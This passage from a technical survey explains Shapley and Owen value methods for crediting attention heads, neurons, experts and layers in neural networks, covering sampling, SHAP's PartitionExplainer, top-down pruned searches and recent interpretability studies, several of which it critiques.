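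But in this case every grouping gives the flat values anyway. When the grouping matters, pairing can reduce the error but usually can't remove it. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) shows that if a player's contributions in an order and its reverse have correlation $\rho$, pairing multiplies the variance by $1 + \rho$ compared with the same number of independent orders. For one interaction term among three components in separate groups, $\rho$ is −1/2, so pairing halves the variance. With five components, $\rho$ is −1/4, so pairing reduces the variance by only a quarter.

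In the three-head game with A and B grouped, every pair of orders gives C 1/2, because C comes last in one order and first in the other. A gets 0 from some pairs and 1/2 from others, and these values average to its Owen value of 1/4.

Pairing can also make estimates less precise. If a head helps when it is added first or last but not in the middle, its two contributions are positively correlated, and the second order adds little information. Researchers should calculate standard errors from the pair averages, since the two orders in a pair are not independent. *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* (2025) uses paired orders to score neurons in networks whose connections carry learned functions instead of single weights.

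#### Storing scores and activations

Storing each coalition's score avoids computing it twice, but random orders seldom repeat a coalition. Of the 58,000 scores for 400 nested orders, about 5,100 would be repeats on average, mostly at the boundaries between blocks. With 400 flat orders, only about 1,300 would be repeats.

Storing activations saves more computation. Restoring a head doesn't change earlier blocks, so a researcher can keep the residual stream from the previous run and recompute only from that head's block onwards. On average, this means running 6.5 of GPT-2 small's 12 blocks.

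#### Regression

The popular method KernelSHAP estimates flat Shapley values by fitting a regression to the scores of random coalitions. In a ten-player example, Mayer and Wüthrich found its paired version more precise than paired orders for the same number of model evaluations. KernelSHAP can't estimate the Owen values of all the heads in one fit, because its regression weights are those of the flat Shapley value, but it could estimate the blocks' totals in a model with too many blocks for an exact calculation.

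### Neuron Shapley and stopping early

Researchers often want to find only the most important components. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, designed an algorithm for this and applied it with mean ablation to filters, the counterparts of neurons in image networks. The image classifier Inception-v3 has 17,216 filters before its final layer, so a single order would require scoring the network 17,217 times.

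Ghorbani and Zou's algorithm removes filters one at a time from the intact network. Once accuracy falls below a threshold, it stops and gives the remaining filters no credit for that order. Ghorbani and Zou report that this truncation reduces the number of runs by a factor of nearly ten.

The algorithm also reduces the number of samples by using an idea from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler looks for the best slot machines without wasting money on the rest. It keeps a confidence interval for each filter's value and continues to sample a filter only while that interval contains the current 100th-largest value. It stops when no such filters are left. On SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, most filters needed fewer than 10,000 samples, compared with around 100,000 for ordinary sampling. The two methods ranked the filters almost identically, with a rank correlation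 of 0.988.

In Inception-v3, removing the ten filters with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou also used negative values to repair a SqueezeNet that classified faces by gender. They removed the filters that most reduced its accuracy on a balanced set of faces, which raised its accuracy on Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%.

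*Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang, 2026) still uses the algorithm, to decide which filters of a ResNet-18 to freeze after each task so that learning new tasks doesn't overwrite them. With the image collection ImageNet split into ten tasks, the network reached 41.3% accuracy, compared with 40.15% for a rival method that keeps 20,000 old images for further training.

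#### Stopping early with groups

The bandit rule also works with nested orders, but it reduces the number of scores less than in proportion to the number of settled heads. An isolated undecided head needs two scores, one before and one after its restoration. If 20 heads remain undecided, an order needs up to 40 scores instead of 145. If all 20 are in two blocks, sampling those blocks separately takes 26.

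Truncation is riskier. It suits metrics like an image classifier's accuracy, which is near zero when most filters are missing, but a logit difference can change even when almost everything is ablated. In the ten-head game, truncation would hide the harm that head 10.0 does when it is the only one of the ten intact. In a nested order, truncation can give whole blocks zero credit at once.

#### Newer ways to find the top components

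*Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier, 2025) describes several newer algorithms for finding the $k$ players with the highest values. One of them, SHAP@K, repeatedly picks one player from the current top $k$ and one from outside it, choosing the two whose confidence intervals overlap most, and samples both again.

Their own method makes the samples of different players correlated. Whether head $i$ ranks above head $j$ depends on the difference between their estimates, which has variance

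$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\varphi_i - \hat\varphi_j) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat\varphi_i) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat\varphi_j) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\varphi_i, \hat\varphi_j)$$

If two heads tend to make large contributions in the same sampled orders, much of the noise cancels when we compare their estimates. Heads that back each other up tend to make large contributions in different orders, so it takes more orders to tell which deserves more credit. In the three-head game, for example, A and B never both earn the point in the same order.

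Kolpaczki and colleagues found that the algorithm with the most accurate values overall is not always the best at finding the top $k$. The choice of algorithm matters even more for Owen values, because a bandit algorithm samples some heads more than others and leaves the lower-ranked ones with rough estimates. The heads' values then no longer add up exactly to their block's total. A researcher who wants a consistent table for heads and blocks should sample complete orders, or search the hierarchy from the top down and divide only the important blocks.

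## Partition explainers and top-down Shapley search

SHAP, a widely used Python library for explaining predictions, includes PartitionExplainer, which searches a hierarchy from the top down to divide credit among input features, such as words or regions of an image. The algorithm requires only a tree of players and a score for each coalition, so it also works for attention heads.

According to SHAP's documentation, the result is the Owen value. But Fulop (2024), in *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, points out that it is a special case of Winter's value for nested groups, in which every group splits into two parts.

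### How the PartitionExplainer divides credit

The players are the leaves of a binary tree. Each node above them is a group containing all the leaves below it, and its two children divide that group in two. In SHAP's code, the algorithm works like this:

1. Score the network with all players ablated and with all players intact. The difference is the credit of the top node, which has a weight of 1.
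2. Split the node into its children, L and R. Let Q be the set of players outside the node that are currently intact. Score two new coalitions, Q with L and Q with R.
3. Calculate two marginal contributions for each child, one with its sibling ablated and one with its sibling intact. Give each of the four half the node's weight and put them in a queue.
4. Take the entry with the largest weighted contribution, ignoring its sign, and split that node in the same way. If the entry belongs to a single player, add the weighted contribution to the player's credit instead.
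5. When the budget runs out, share each remaining entry's weighted contribution equally among the players below its node.

The credits add up to $v(N)$ wherever the search stops.

If the budget is large enough to reach every leaf, the result has a simple form. Suppose leaf $i$ is $d$ splits below the top, and let $B_1, \dots, B_d$ be the sibling groups along its path. Two siblings are equally likely to arrive in either order, so each sibling group is intact in half of the orders, independently of the others. The value of $i$ is therefore its plain average marginal contribution over all $2^d$ ways to leave the sibling groups intact or ablate them:

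$$\mathrm{Ow}_i = \frac{1}{2^d} \sum_{R \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\}} \bigl[v(B_R \cup \{i\}) - v(B_R)\bigr]$$

Here $B_R$ contains all the players in the sibling groups that $R$ selects. The formula has no factorials because the Shapley weights for two players are both 1/2.

The three-head game, in which the task needs C and at least one of A and B, is a quick way to check this. In the tree that joins A and C first, C's siblings are A and then B:

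| Intact before C | Score before | Score after | Contribution of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The average is 3/4, which is C's Owen value when A and C share a group. The formula also gives the Owen values already found for the other two heads, 1/4 for A and 0 for B.

#### Stopping early

With a budget of four scores, the search of this tree stops after the first split. The pair AC receives the full credit of one point, which is divided equally, so A and C get 1/2 each.

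With six scores, the answer depends on a tie that the code breaks at random. The pair has one queue entry with B ablated and another with B intact, and both have a weighted contribution of 1/2. If the code splits the first entry, A and C still get 1/2 each. If it splits the second, they get 1/4 and 3/4, which happen to be the exact values.

The code also has a faster setting that follows only one context down the tree, with siblings either always ablated or always intact. This takes $2n$ scores for $n$ players and shares the leftover interactions equally within each group. In the three-head game, keeping the siblings intact gives C a credit of 1 and gives A and B none, the same misleading result as ablating one head at a time. Keeping the siblings ablated gives A and C a credit of 1/2 each.

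SHAP's example notebook *Simple California Demo 2.0* suggests that these two extremes explain why its binary-tree values are close to the flat Shapley values. It argues that a feature's contributions with everything else masked and with everything else present "bound the feature's attribution". That bound doesn't hold in general. In the three-head game, A contributes 0 in both cases, but its flat value is 1/6 and its value in this tree is 1/4.

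### What a full search costs

In a balanced tree with 8 leaves, each leaf is three splits from the top and has 2³ = 8 contexts. That makes 64 marginal contributions in all.

Many of these share a score, so fewer coalitions need to be run. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) counts them by noting that each split needs two new scores and creates four queue entries. A tree of depth $d$ therefore needs $a(d) = 4a(d-1) + 2$ scores below the top, or 2, 10 and 42 for depths 1, 2 and 3. The paper's closed formula is off by one level and gives 10 for depth 3. With the empty and full coalitions included, 8 leaves need 44 of the 256 possible coalitions. A perfectly balanced tree with $n$ leaves needs $(2n^2 + 4)/3$, which is why SHAP's documentation describes the runtime as quadratic.

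The saving depends on how balanced the tree is. For GPT-2 small's 12 blocks, a balanced tree needs 108 coalitions. A researcher might naturally join the blocks in a chain instead, splitting off block 1 from the rest, then block 2, and so on, but this tree needs all 4,096 coalitions, as many as the flat Shapley value.

### Putting heads or neurons in place of features

To use the PartitionExplainer on the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a researcher can present each head to SHAP as a feature that is either 1 or 0:

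1. Give SHAP a row of 144 ones to explain and a row of 144 zeros as the background. When SHAP masks a feature, it replaces the 1 with a 0, so every row it produces is a list of gates.
2. Write a function that takes such a row, ablates the heads marked 0, runs the model on a fixed set of prompts and returns the average logit difference.
3. Supply the tree as a table with 143 rows, one for each merge. Each row lists the two nodes that merge, a distance and the number of heads in the new group.
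4. Raise the limit on evaluations, which is 500 by default.

The third step matters because SHAP otherwise builds a tree from correlations between features, and a row of ones has none. Only negative distances affect the values. A negative distance makes the search stop at that node and share its credit equally, which is useful if the researcher wants totals for some sublayers without dividing them.

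A balanced tree over the blocks, with a balanced tree over the heads inside each block, needs 17,068 scores for exact values, compared with about 100 million for the two-level Owen value. That cuts computing time from almost four years to about six hours.

Assigning credit to individual neurons still takes a lot of computation. A balanced tree over the 3,072 neurons of a single MLP sublayer would need about seven million scores, so most of the neurons would have to share credit equally with their neighbours.

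Equal sharing is harder to justify for network components than for images. SHAP's older notebook *Partition explainer* recommends the method for text and images because it makes sense to give credit to a continuous chunk of the input. For tables, it warns that sharing credit between features in the same cluster can be undesirable. Attention heads are more like the columns of a table, because heads 4 and 5 of a layer are no more closely related than heads 4 and 11. With the default limit of 500 scores, many heads would get identical credits only because the search never separated them.

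### Groupings that nobody chose

The large reduction in computation comes from adding groups that the architecture doesn't contain. A binary tree over the 12 heads of one sublayer has ten such groups between the sublayer and the individual heads. The researcher may have created them just by listing the heads in numerical order. There are about 13.7 billion different binary trees for 12 heads.

These extra groups affect the results. Suppose a task needs all 12 heads of a sublayer. Without the extra groups, each head gets 1/12. Because 12 is not a power of two, even the most balanced binary tree has four heads three splits from the top and eight heads four splits from the top. The first four get 1/8 each and the other eight get 1/16 each, although all 12 affect the score in the same way.

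One way to avoid the problem is to use a method that allows more than two children per node. Fulop developed one for any nested hierarchy, and SHAP now has a CoalitionExplainer that accepts such hierarchies. The number of scores needed at each level grows as $2^K$ for $K$ siblings, so 12 blocks of 12 heads again require about 100 million scores. In the example notebook, the CoalitionExplainer reproduces the exact Shapley values for a flat hierarchy and the PartitionExplainer's values for a binary one. The notebook passes its other two hierarchies to the PartitionExplainer instead, apparently by mistake, so anyone using mixed hierarchies should first test the CoalitionExplainer on a small game with known values.

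Another solution is to keep the binary tree but shuffle the players. The researcher randomly assigns the blocks to places in the upper tree and the heads to places within their block, computes the values, and repeats with new shuffles. The average over all shuffles is exactly the two-level Owen value. The values from every tree satisfy efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom, averaging over the shuffles restores the two symmetry conditions, and only the Owen value satisfies all five. In the three-head game, C gets 1/2, 3/4 and 3/4 in the three possible trees, and the average is 2/3, its flat Shapley value.

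One shuffled tree over 144 heads takes about as much compute as 118 nested orders, and a pilot run could show which gives smaller errors. Even a few shuffles are worth running, because if a head's credit changes a lot between them, much of that credit comes from the arbitrary groups.

### Trees built from data

If a binary tree has to contain extra groups, it would be better to choose them for a reason. Two 2026 papers try to do this for images.

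#### ShapBPT

SHAP's standard tree for images cuts the picture into rectangles, halving the longer side each time. Rashid and colleagues instead start from single pixels and repeatedly merge neighbouring regions with similar colours and compact shapes. They then run essentially the same search as PartitionExplainer on the resulting tree. They aim to reach the relevant object in as few splits as possible, since each additional level multiplies the computation by about four.

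They compared the two trees in seven experiments with different models and datasets, and on average theirs did better on every measure of accuracy. In a small study, 20 people each ranked four explanations for four images. The new method came first in 51% of the rankings, compared with 33% for GradCAM, a method based on gradients, and 6% for SHAP's rectangles. Its advantage over the rectangles was clear, but the one over GradCAM was only marginally significant (p = 0.079).

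The most informative experiment here used an artificial model whose score is the proportion of the object's pixels that are visible. This score has no interactions, so every tree gives the same values once the search is complete. The new tree still needed far fewer evaluations to get a good result, so its advantage in this experiment came entirely from a faster search. The experiment gives no evidence that the new tree's groups divide interactions more sensibly.

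The faster search could also work for network components. When the PartitionExplainer stops early, it splits credit equally among the members of a group, which introduces little error if they have similar values. A researcher could merge heads that behave alike, for example those with similar attention patterns. Heads have no counterpart to neighbouring pixels, though, so any pair could merge and the choice of similarity measure would determine the whole tree. Rashid and colleagues found that leaving colour out of their similarity measure reduced the best overlap with the true object by 24%.

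#### O-Shap

Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, require that if the model recognises a category in a small segment, it also recognises it in the larger segment that contains it in the tree. For example, if a dog's face alone is enough for the label "dog", the segment around the face must get that label too. To meet this condition, they find segments by edge detection and then merge neighbouring ones that get similar scores when everything else is masked.

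The evidence that O-Shap's trees are better is mixed. On a set of ImageNet pictures with outlined objects, O-Shap's explanations overlapped the objects by 0.338 on average, compared with 0.278 for SHAP and 0.225 for h-Shap, a hierarchical method that skips parts of the image. But O-Shap scored 0.471 on agreement with the boxes drawn around the objects, below SHAP's 0.615 and h-Shap's 0.494.

The proof that merging satisfies the condition also has a gap, because it assumes that a merged segment's score is about the average of its parts' scores. This assumption fails in the three-head game, where A and C each score 0 alone but 1 together. The merging rule also can't distinguish between joining A with C and joining A with B, since all three heads score 0 alone. Yet C gets 3/4 from the tree built by the first merge and 1/2 from the tree built by the second.

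For network components, the consistency condition is more useful as a warning sign than as a requirement, because the Owen value is well defined for any tree. If a head raises the score alone but its sublayer does not, something else in the sublayer must be offsetting the head's effect, and the researcher should examine the sublayer's individual components.

The Owen value violates an axiom that Zhou and colleagues list as one of its properties. The axiom requires every member of a group to get 0 if the group as a whole never changes the score, which would make it unnecessary to look inside such a group. In Calvo and Gutiérrez's game with a helper and a suppressor, the pair never changes the score, yet its members get Owen values of +1/4 and −1/4.

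### Skipping unimportant branches

The PartitionExplainer leaves unpromising branches until last, while h-Shap (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2021, *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*) drops them permanently. h-Shap divides an image into a few parts and computes their Shapley values in a small game. It then divides only the parts whose values exceed a threshold and repeats the process within each, down to the smallest regions.

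h-Shap assumes that every part of an uninformative area is also uninformative. This is reasonable when the question is whether a picture contains some object, because an area contains the object if any part of it shows the object, whatever the other parts show. Rashid and colleagues left h-Shap out of their comparison because it handles only yes-or-no games of this kind.

When the assumption holds, the search needs far fewer scores. A game with $\gamma$ players needs at most $2^\gamma$ scores, and the number of games grows with the number of relevant regions times the depth of the tree. In the binary tree over GPT-2 small's 144 heads, no head is more than eight splits from the top. If only five heads mattered, a search that evaluated each game once would need at most 82 scores instead of 17,068. In Zhou and colleagues' timings on images, h-Shap was also faster, taking 0.48 seconds per picture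 on one network, compared with 3.65 for SHAP and 2.52 for O-Shap.

#### When skipping is safe

A simple condition makes it safe to drop a group $G$ from an Owen calculation: restoring a component must never lower the score. For any set $T$ of the group's members and any set $Q$ of intact players outside it,

$$v(Q) \le v(Q \cup T) \le v(Q \cup G)$$

If the whole group adds nothing to $Q$, the two ends are equal, so no part of the group adds anything. More generally, no member's Owen value can exceed the group's total, so a threshold of 0.01 can't exclude a head whose value is above 0.01.

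This guarantee requires the group's total to include all the contexts in the Owen formula. Playing each small game only once, with everything outside the node ablated, takes much less compute, but the guarantee can then fail even when no component does harm. In the three-head game with A and B grouped, the first split gives 1/2 to the pair and 1/2 to C. The search then divides the pair while C is ablated. Neither backup adds to the score without C, so both get 0 and the search drops them, even though ablating both would reduce the full model's score to 0.

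#### A helpful and a harmful head in the same layer

Real networks also violate the condition, because some components lower the score. In layer 10 of GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found both a name mover head (10.0) and a negative name mover head (10.7).

Suppose that on some set of prompts one attention head raises the logit difference by 0.8, another in the same layer lowers it by 0.8, and the layer's other heads do nothing. The attention sublayer's total is then 0 in every context. A pruned search drops the sublayer at any threshold, so the researcher never learns that it contains two of the most influential heads in the model. Computing the total more precisely doesn't help, because its true value is 0.

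The PartitionExplainer can make the same mistake. It puts this sublayer at the back of the queue and, if the budget runs out first, divides the sublayer's credit of 0 equally among the 12 heads. With enough budget, it reaches the heads and gives them +0.8 and −0.8.

A few extra scores can detect this cancellation. Before dropping a sublayer, the researcher can restore a random selection of its heads, including each with probability 1/2, while keeping the rest of the network intact. In half of these selections, exactly one of the two heads is present and the score shifts by 0.8. The probability that five selections all miss the cancellation is 1/32. The test works less well when the opposing effects are small or spread over many components, as they may be among the thousands of neurons in an MLP sublayer.

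### Learning masks at every level at once

A top-down search has to evaluate a group before its members. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by considering all levels together. It attaches an adjustable mask to every attention sublayer, MLP sublayer, head and neuron. A mask of 1 passes on the component's normal output, a mask of 0 replaces it with its output on an altered prompt, and values in between mix the two.

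Training adjusts all the masks at once to keep the output close to the full model's, keep the right answer ahead of the wrong one, and switch off as many components as possible. At the end, each mask becomes either 0 or 1, and switching off a group also switches off everything inside it.

They tested the method on GPT-2 small with three tasks: indirect object identification, choosing the pronoun that fits a name, and completing a sentence about a war with an end year later than its start year.

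| Task | Heads removed | MLP neurons removed | Accuracy of the remaining circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 76.4% | 73.6% | 95.8% |
| Pronouns | 77.8% | 91.1% | 98.4% |
| Later year | 93.8% | 90.9% | 99.2% |

For the task with years, only nine heads remain. Training took 350 seconds and about 6 GB of memory, compared with 2,756 seconds and 33 GB for Edge Pruning, an earlier method that removes connections between components. The newer method also worked on Llama 3.1 8B with a single 40 GB graphics processor.

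Because each head has its own mask, training can keep a helpful head and remove a harmful one from the same layer, but it can't measure the harm. The results for indirect object identification suggest that removing harmful components may be part of how the method succeeds. Its circuit has a logit difference of 5.01, compared with 3.62 for Edge Pruning's, but its output probabilities are further from the full model's. The training objective rewards a large lead for the right name, which favors removing components that reduce that lead.

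The masks also show which components are enough for the task, but they don't measure how much each one contributes. In the three-head game, the smallest working circuit contains C and either A or B. Training the masks would keep one of these two backups and discard the other, although they are identical.

Something similar may have happened in GPT-2 small. Haider and colleagues report that their circuit for indirect object identification has no attention in layer 8. But heads 8.6 and 8.10, two S-inhibition heads in that layer, have positive Owen values under every grouping in Aghilar and colleagues' ten-head game. The two experiments used different prompts and replacements, and the S-inhibition heads in layer 7 may be sufficient without them. A researcher who used the masks to decide which heads to include in an Owen calculation would have left out both heads.

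## Studies that credit networks at more than one level

Several studies assign credit at two levels of a network, and one uses a method close to Owen's. As of early December 2026, however, no preprint appears to report full Owen values for attention heads or neurons.

Researchers already use Owen values for text. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) describes a method that divides the reward for a model's response among its phrases, taking the hierarchy from a grammatical parse and computing the values with SHAP. *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization* (2026) divides the reward for a generated search query among its segments, but it scores only unbroken runs of segments, which aren't the same sets the Owen value uses. For example, if segments 1 and 2 form one group and segments 3 and 4 form another, the Owen value requires the score of segments 1, 2 and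 4 together, which isn't an unbroken run, and doesn't use the score of segments 2 and 3.

Owen's scheme uses a single score for the whole model to determine credit at both levels. While the members of one group are added, every other group is either completely intact or completely ablated. Most of the studies of network components lack at least one of these features.

### A separate game inside each head or block

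Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, divide each attention head's importance among its query, key and value. They compare two prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". They also run the answers "Paris" and "Rome" through the model separately and subtract one result from the other to get a direction in the residual stream. A head is important if switching from one prompt to the other moves its output far in that direction.

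The query, key and value are the three players. A player in the coalition keeps its activations from the first prompt, and an absent player takes them from the second. If $s(\cdot)$ is the head's importance when the listed players are present, the query's Shapley value is

$$\varphi_Q = \tfrac13\bigl[s(Q) - s(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac16\bigl[s(QK) - s(K)\bigr] + \tfrac16\bigl[s(QV) - s(V)\bigr] + \tfrac13\bigl[s(QKV) - s(KV)\bigr]$$

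The formulas for the key and the value have the same form. Each head needs eight coalitions. Replacing all three players reproduces the head's output on the second prompt, so the three credits add up to the head's own credit.

Saurez and colleagues use the three values to score the connection from an earlier component $i$ to head $j$:

$$E_{i \to j} = s_j \left( \varphi_Q R^Q_{i \to j} + \varphi_K R^K_{i \to j} + \varphi_V R^V_{i \to j} \right)$$

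$s_j$ is the total importance of head $j$, and $R^Q_{i \to j}$ is the fraction of the relevant signal in its query that comes from component $i$. For each of the three channels, the fractions sum to 1 over all earlier components, so the formula distributes exactly $s_j$ if the three Shapley values also sum to 1. But as defined, the Shapley values sum to the head's importance. Saurez and colleagues presumably divide by that total first, since they call the values "ratios" in their algorithm. The printed algorithm also multiplies by the importance of head $j$ a second time, so anyone who reimplements the method should check the scale.

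For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the name mover heads' credit goes mainly to their queries, and the S-inhibition heads' credit goes mainly to their keys. The name mover result makes sense, since the S-inhibition heads are thought to steer where the name movers attend.

But the game changes only one head's query, key and value, measures only that head's output, and holds every other component fixed. An Owen value would also include coalitions in which the S-inhibition heads are ablated. In those coalitions, a name mover's query would carry much less useful information, so its marginal contribution would probably shrink. Computing those values by sampling would require scoring the whole model 433 times for each nested order, because the 144 heads have 432 queries, keys and values in total.

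A head's local score can even have the opposite sign to its effect in a coalition game. Saurez and colleagues report negative contributions for the duplicate token heads. In Aghilar and colleagues' ten-head game, the duplicate token head 3.0 raised the logit difference in every coalition. Both results can be right, because a head's own output can point away from the answer while it gives later heads information they need.

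The method finds circuits almost as well as gradient-based methods do. One benchmark measures how far circuits of different sizes fall short of the full model's behaviour, so 0 is the best score. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the method scored 0.06 and two gradient methods each scored 0.03. On Llama 3.2 1B, it scored 0.02 and the gradient methods scored 0.02 and 0.01. Saurez and colleagues don't compare their Shapley weights with equal weights for the three channels, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the Shapley weights improve the circuits.

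*All for 1-Bit* has a similar design one level up. Its first game has whole blocks as players and uses the full model's loss to determine how much storage each block gets in the compressed model. A second game inside each block divides that storage among the block's parts, based on how much compressing a part changes the direction and size of the block's output, without running the rest of the model.

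On Llama 3.2 3B, equal storage for every block gave a perplexity of 30.47 (lower is better). Using the first game reduced it to 25.52, and adding the second reduced it to 24.21. Dividing storage within blocks therefore helped, but much less than dividing it between them. In the second game, the measured error cannot fall as more parts are compressed, so a part gets no credit for cancelling another's error. This is reasonable for a storage budget, but it hides this kind of interaction, which an attribution should reveal.

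The Owen value also uses a second game inside each group, the stand-in game, but that game's score is derived from the game between groups. Both of these studies instead use an unrelated local score. Multiplying the local shares by the group's total makes them sum to that total, as rescaling flat values does, but it doesn't turn them into Owen values.

### Heads compared without ablation

*Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) multiplies a weight for each layer by each head's share of that layer's attention output. The resulting score covers two levels but does not use coalitions. The paper uses ablation only to check the scores afterwards, and removing the heads with the largest contributions reduced performance.

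Bouchaffra's May 2026 study uses the language of coalitions but computes its scores without ablating any heads. It runs the intact model on 500 school maths problems and calculates the joint entropy of the positions that heads in the same layer attend to most.

This score is not causal, because it doesn't depend on how the model uses a head's output. A head with varied attention gets a high score even if no later component uses its output, while a head that always attends to the same position gets 0 even if the model fails without it.

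Bouchaffra calculates the importance of head $i$ as

$$\phi_i = H_i + \tfrac12 \sum_{j \ne i} I(i;j)$$

where $H_i$ is the entropy of the head's positions and $I(i;j)$ is its mutual information with head $j$. The plus sign is a mistake. By the paper's own general formula, the interaction term of a pair is $H_{ij} - H_i - H_j$, which is *minus* the mutual information. If two heads always attend to the same positions and each has an entropy of 5, their joint entropy is also 5 and each should get 2.5. The printed formula gives each of them 7.5, so redundancy raises a head's importance instead of lowering it.

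A bigger problem with the data is that nearly every pair of heads in BERT's first layer has a mutual information of 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500, the number of maths problems. The calculation gives this value whenever each problem produces a different list of positions in every head, because any head's list then identifies the problem, and with it every other head's list. Bouchaffra interprets the value as uniform redundancy, but unrelated heads that never repeated a list would give the same value. The same effect probably explains the three-way redundancy that the paper presents as its main finding.

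Pruning by this score still beat random pruning when many heads were removed. Removing 20% of the heads in each layer of GPT-2 raised perplexity on the maths problems from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random removal. When the study removed fewer than about 12% of the heads, random removal sometimes did better. Random removal is also a weak comparison. Layers matter here only because the study chooses which heads to remove within each layer, and it doesn't define a game between layers.

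### Experts averaged by layer

Dixit and colleagues score the whole model, but they first compute flat values for Mixtral's 256 experts and only then average them by layer. Their nine tasks cover arithmetic with long numbers, identifying the language of a sentence, and naming capital cities.

The early layers had high averages on every task. Beyond those, arithmetic relied mostly on the middle layers, while recalling capitals relied on the first and last layers and hardly at all on the middle. The experts in layers 0 to 5 had similar values across all the tasks, while those in later layers had similar values only across tasks of the same type.

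The same expert dominated the first layer in all three areas. To see whether the rest of the model also contained redundant experts, Dixit and colleagues ranked all 256 experts by their contribution to arithmetic, removed some, and tested the model on GSM8K, a harder set of school maths problems. The intact model solved about 65% of the problems.

| Experts removed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
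| The lowest-ranked one | Slight increase |
| The lowest 5 | 4% drop on average |
| The lowest 70 | 14% drop |
| One of the highest-ranked | Similar to removing the lowest 70 |
| The highest 40 | Falls to zero |

This is good evidence that the ranking of individual experts is meaningful, especially since the test used different problems from those used to compute the ranking. It doesn't validate the layer averages, because none of these tests removes a whole layer.

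Those averages can be very different from the layers' own Shapley values. Suppose a task needs one particular expert, C, in one layer and any one of the eight experts in another layer. Both layers are indispensable, so each gets 1/2 in the game between layers. When the nine experts are separate players, one of the eight gets credit only if C is added before all of them, which happens in one ninth of the orderings. The eight therefore share 1/9, and C gets 8/9. Averaged over the eight experts in each layer, C's layer gets 1/9, eight times the other layer's 1/72.

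If the task instead needs C and *all* eight experts in the other layer, each of the nine gets 1/9. The layer averages are reversed, with 1/72 for C's layer and 1/9 for the other. Each layer's own value is still 1/2. Low averages in the middle layers on capital cities could therefore mean that those layers do little for the task, or that they contain many experts that can replace one another.

Dixit and colleagues could have estimated the layers' own values with an experiment of the same size. Each of their 1,000 orders needs 257 scores, and would have needed the same number if they had shuffled the 32 layers first and then the eight experts inside each. This would have estimated each expert's Owen value, and the eight estimates in a layer would have added up to the estimate for that layer.

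### Attention and MLP sublayers within a block

#### Sublayers and blocks as separate players

In *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, an early study of this kind, Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) treat every attention and MLP sublayer as a separate player, without grouping them into blocks. To limit the computation, they remove at most four sublayers at a time, and only consecutive ones. For the 64 sublayers of Llama 3 8B, this leaves about 250 configurations instead of 2⁶⁴.

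A few sublayers near the input received much of the credit. The top three accounted for 29.1% of it in Llama 3 8B, 37.0% in Llama 3 70B and 37.5% in Mixtral. In Llama 3 8B, these "cornerstone" sublayers were the first attention sublayer and the first two MLPs. Removing a single cornerstone could reduce the model to random guessing, while removing any other sublayer had little effect.

The paper lists Mixtral's second expert layer as a cornerstone in its table, but the fourth in its text. Dixit and colleagues probably found their dominant expert in that second expert layer. They call it the first layer, but they number layers from zero and add that it isn't the input layer.

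Zhang and colleagues accept that their shortcut inflates the values but say that it preserves the ranking. It preserves the ranking only if the coalitions they leave out would have added almost nothing. When two sublayers four or more places apart can compensate for each other's removal, the shortcut never removes both at once, so both look unimportant.

Sun and colleagues use their window of neighbouring blocks to value whole blocks, then delete fewer weights from blocks with higher values. With 70% of all weights in LLaMA-7B deleted, distributing the deletions this way lowered perplexity from 70.84 to 34.95 when they used Wanda to choose the weights, and from 18.42 to 15.10 when they used SparseGPT. The intact model has a perplexity of 5.68.

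Their printed formula for the Shapley value inverts the weight, so the empty coalition in a three-player game gets 3 instead of 1/3. They also don't say which weight they use inside the window. This matters for the study that comes closest to Owen's scheme.

Some newer work also treats whole layers as players. *TACTICL* (2026) runs every combination of layers in TabPFNv2, a model for tabular data, and computes exact Shapley values from the results. Those scores would be enough to calculate Owen values for any grouping of the layers. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) trains a small network to predict the score of any combination of layers in a language model, then estimates Shapley values from the predictions. The same method could reduce the compute needed to sample nested orders, if the predictions are accurate enough.

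#### Marini's split blocks

Marini's (2026) bachelor thesis from Leiden, *Pruning-aware Shapley values estimation for Large Language Models nonuniform semistructured pruning*, extends Sun and colleagues' window to sublayers. The window contains five blocks. In the block being measured, the attention and MLP sublayers can be present or absent independently, while each of the other four blocks is present or absent as a whole.

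Within the window, these are exactly the coalitions that the Owen value uses, with blocks as groups and sublayers as members. Each window has 2⁶ = 64 of them, which makes 2,048 for the 32 blocks of Llama 2 7B. If all ten sublayers in a window varied independently, each window would need 1,024 coalitions.

Marini compares two ways to treat a sublayer or block as absent. Removal-based values are computed by skipping it, as Sun and colleagues do. Pruning-aware values are computed by keeping it running but deleting two of every four neighbouring weights. Nvidia's chips can use this 2:4 pattern to speed up computation.

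To test the values, Marini prunes the model step by step, starting with the lowest-valued block or sublayer, and measures perplexity after each step. The area under the resulting curve summarises the damage, so a lower number means a better ranking. These are the total areas when the pruning method deletes the smallest weights, which is called magnitude pruning:

| Model | Removal-based: blocks | Removal-based: split | Pruning-aware: blocks | Pruning-aware: split |
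|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4,080 | 6,084 | 3,959 | 1,993 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,487 | 2,577 | 1,080 | 848 |
| Llama 2 7B | 276 | 292 | 262 | 261 |
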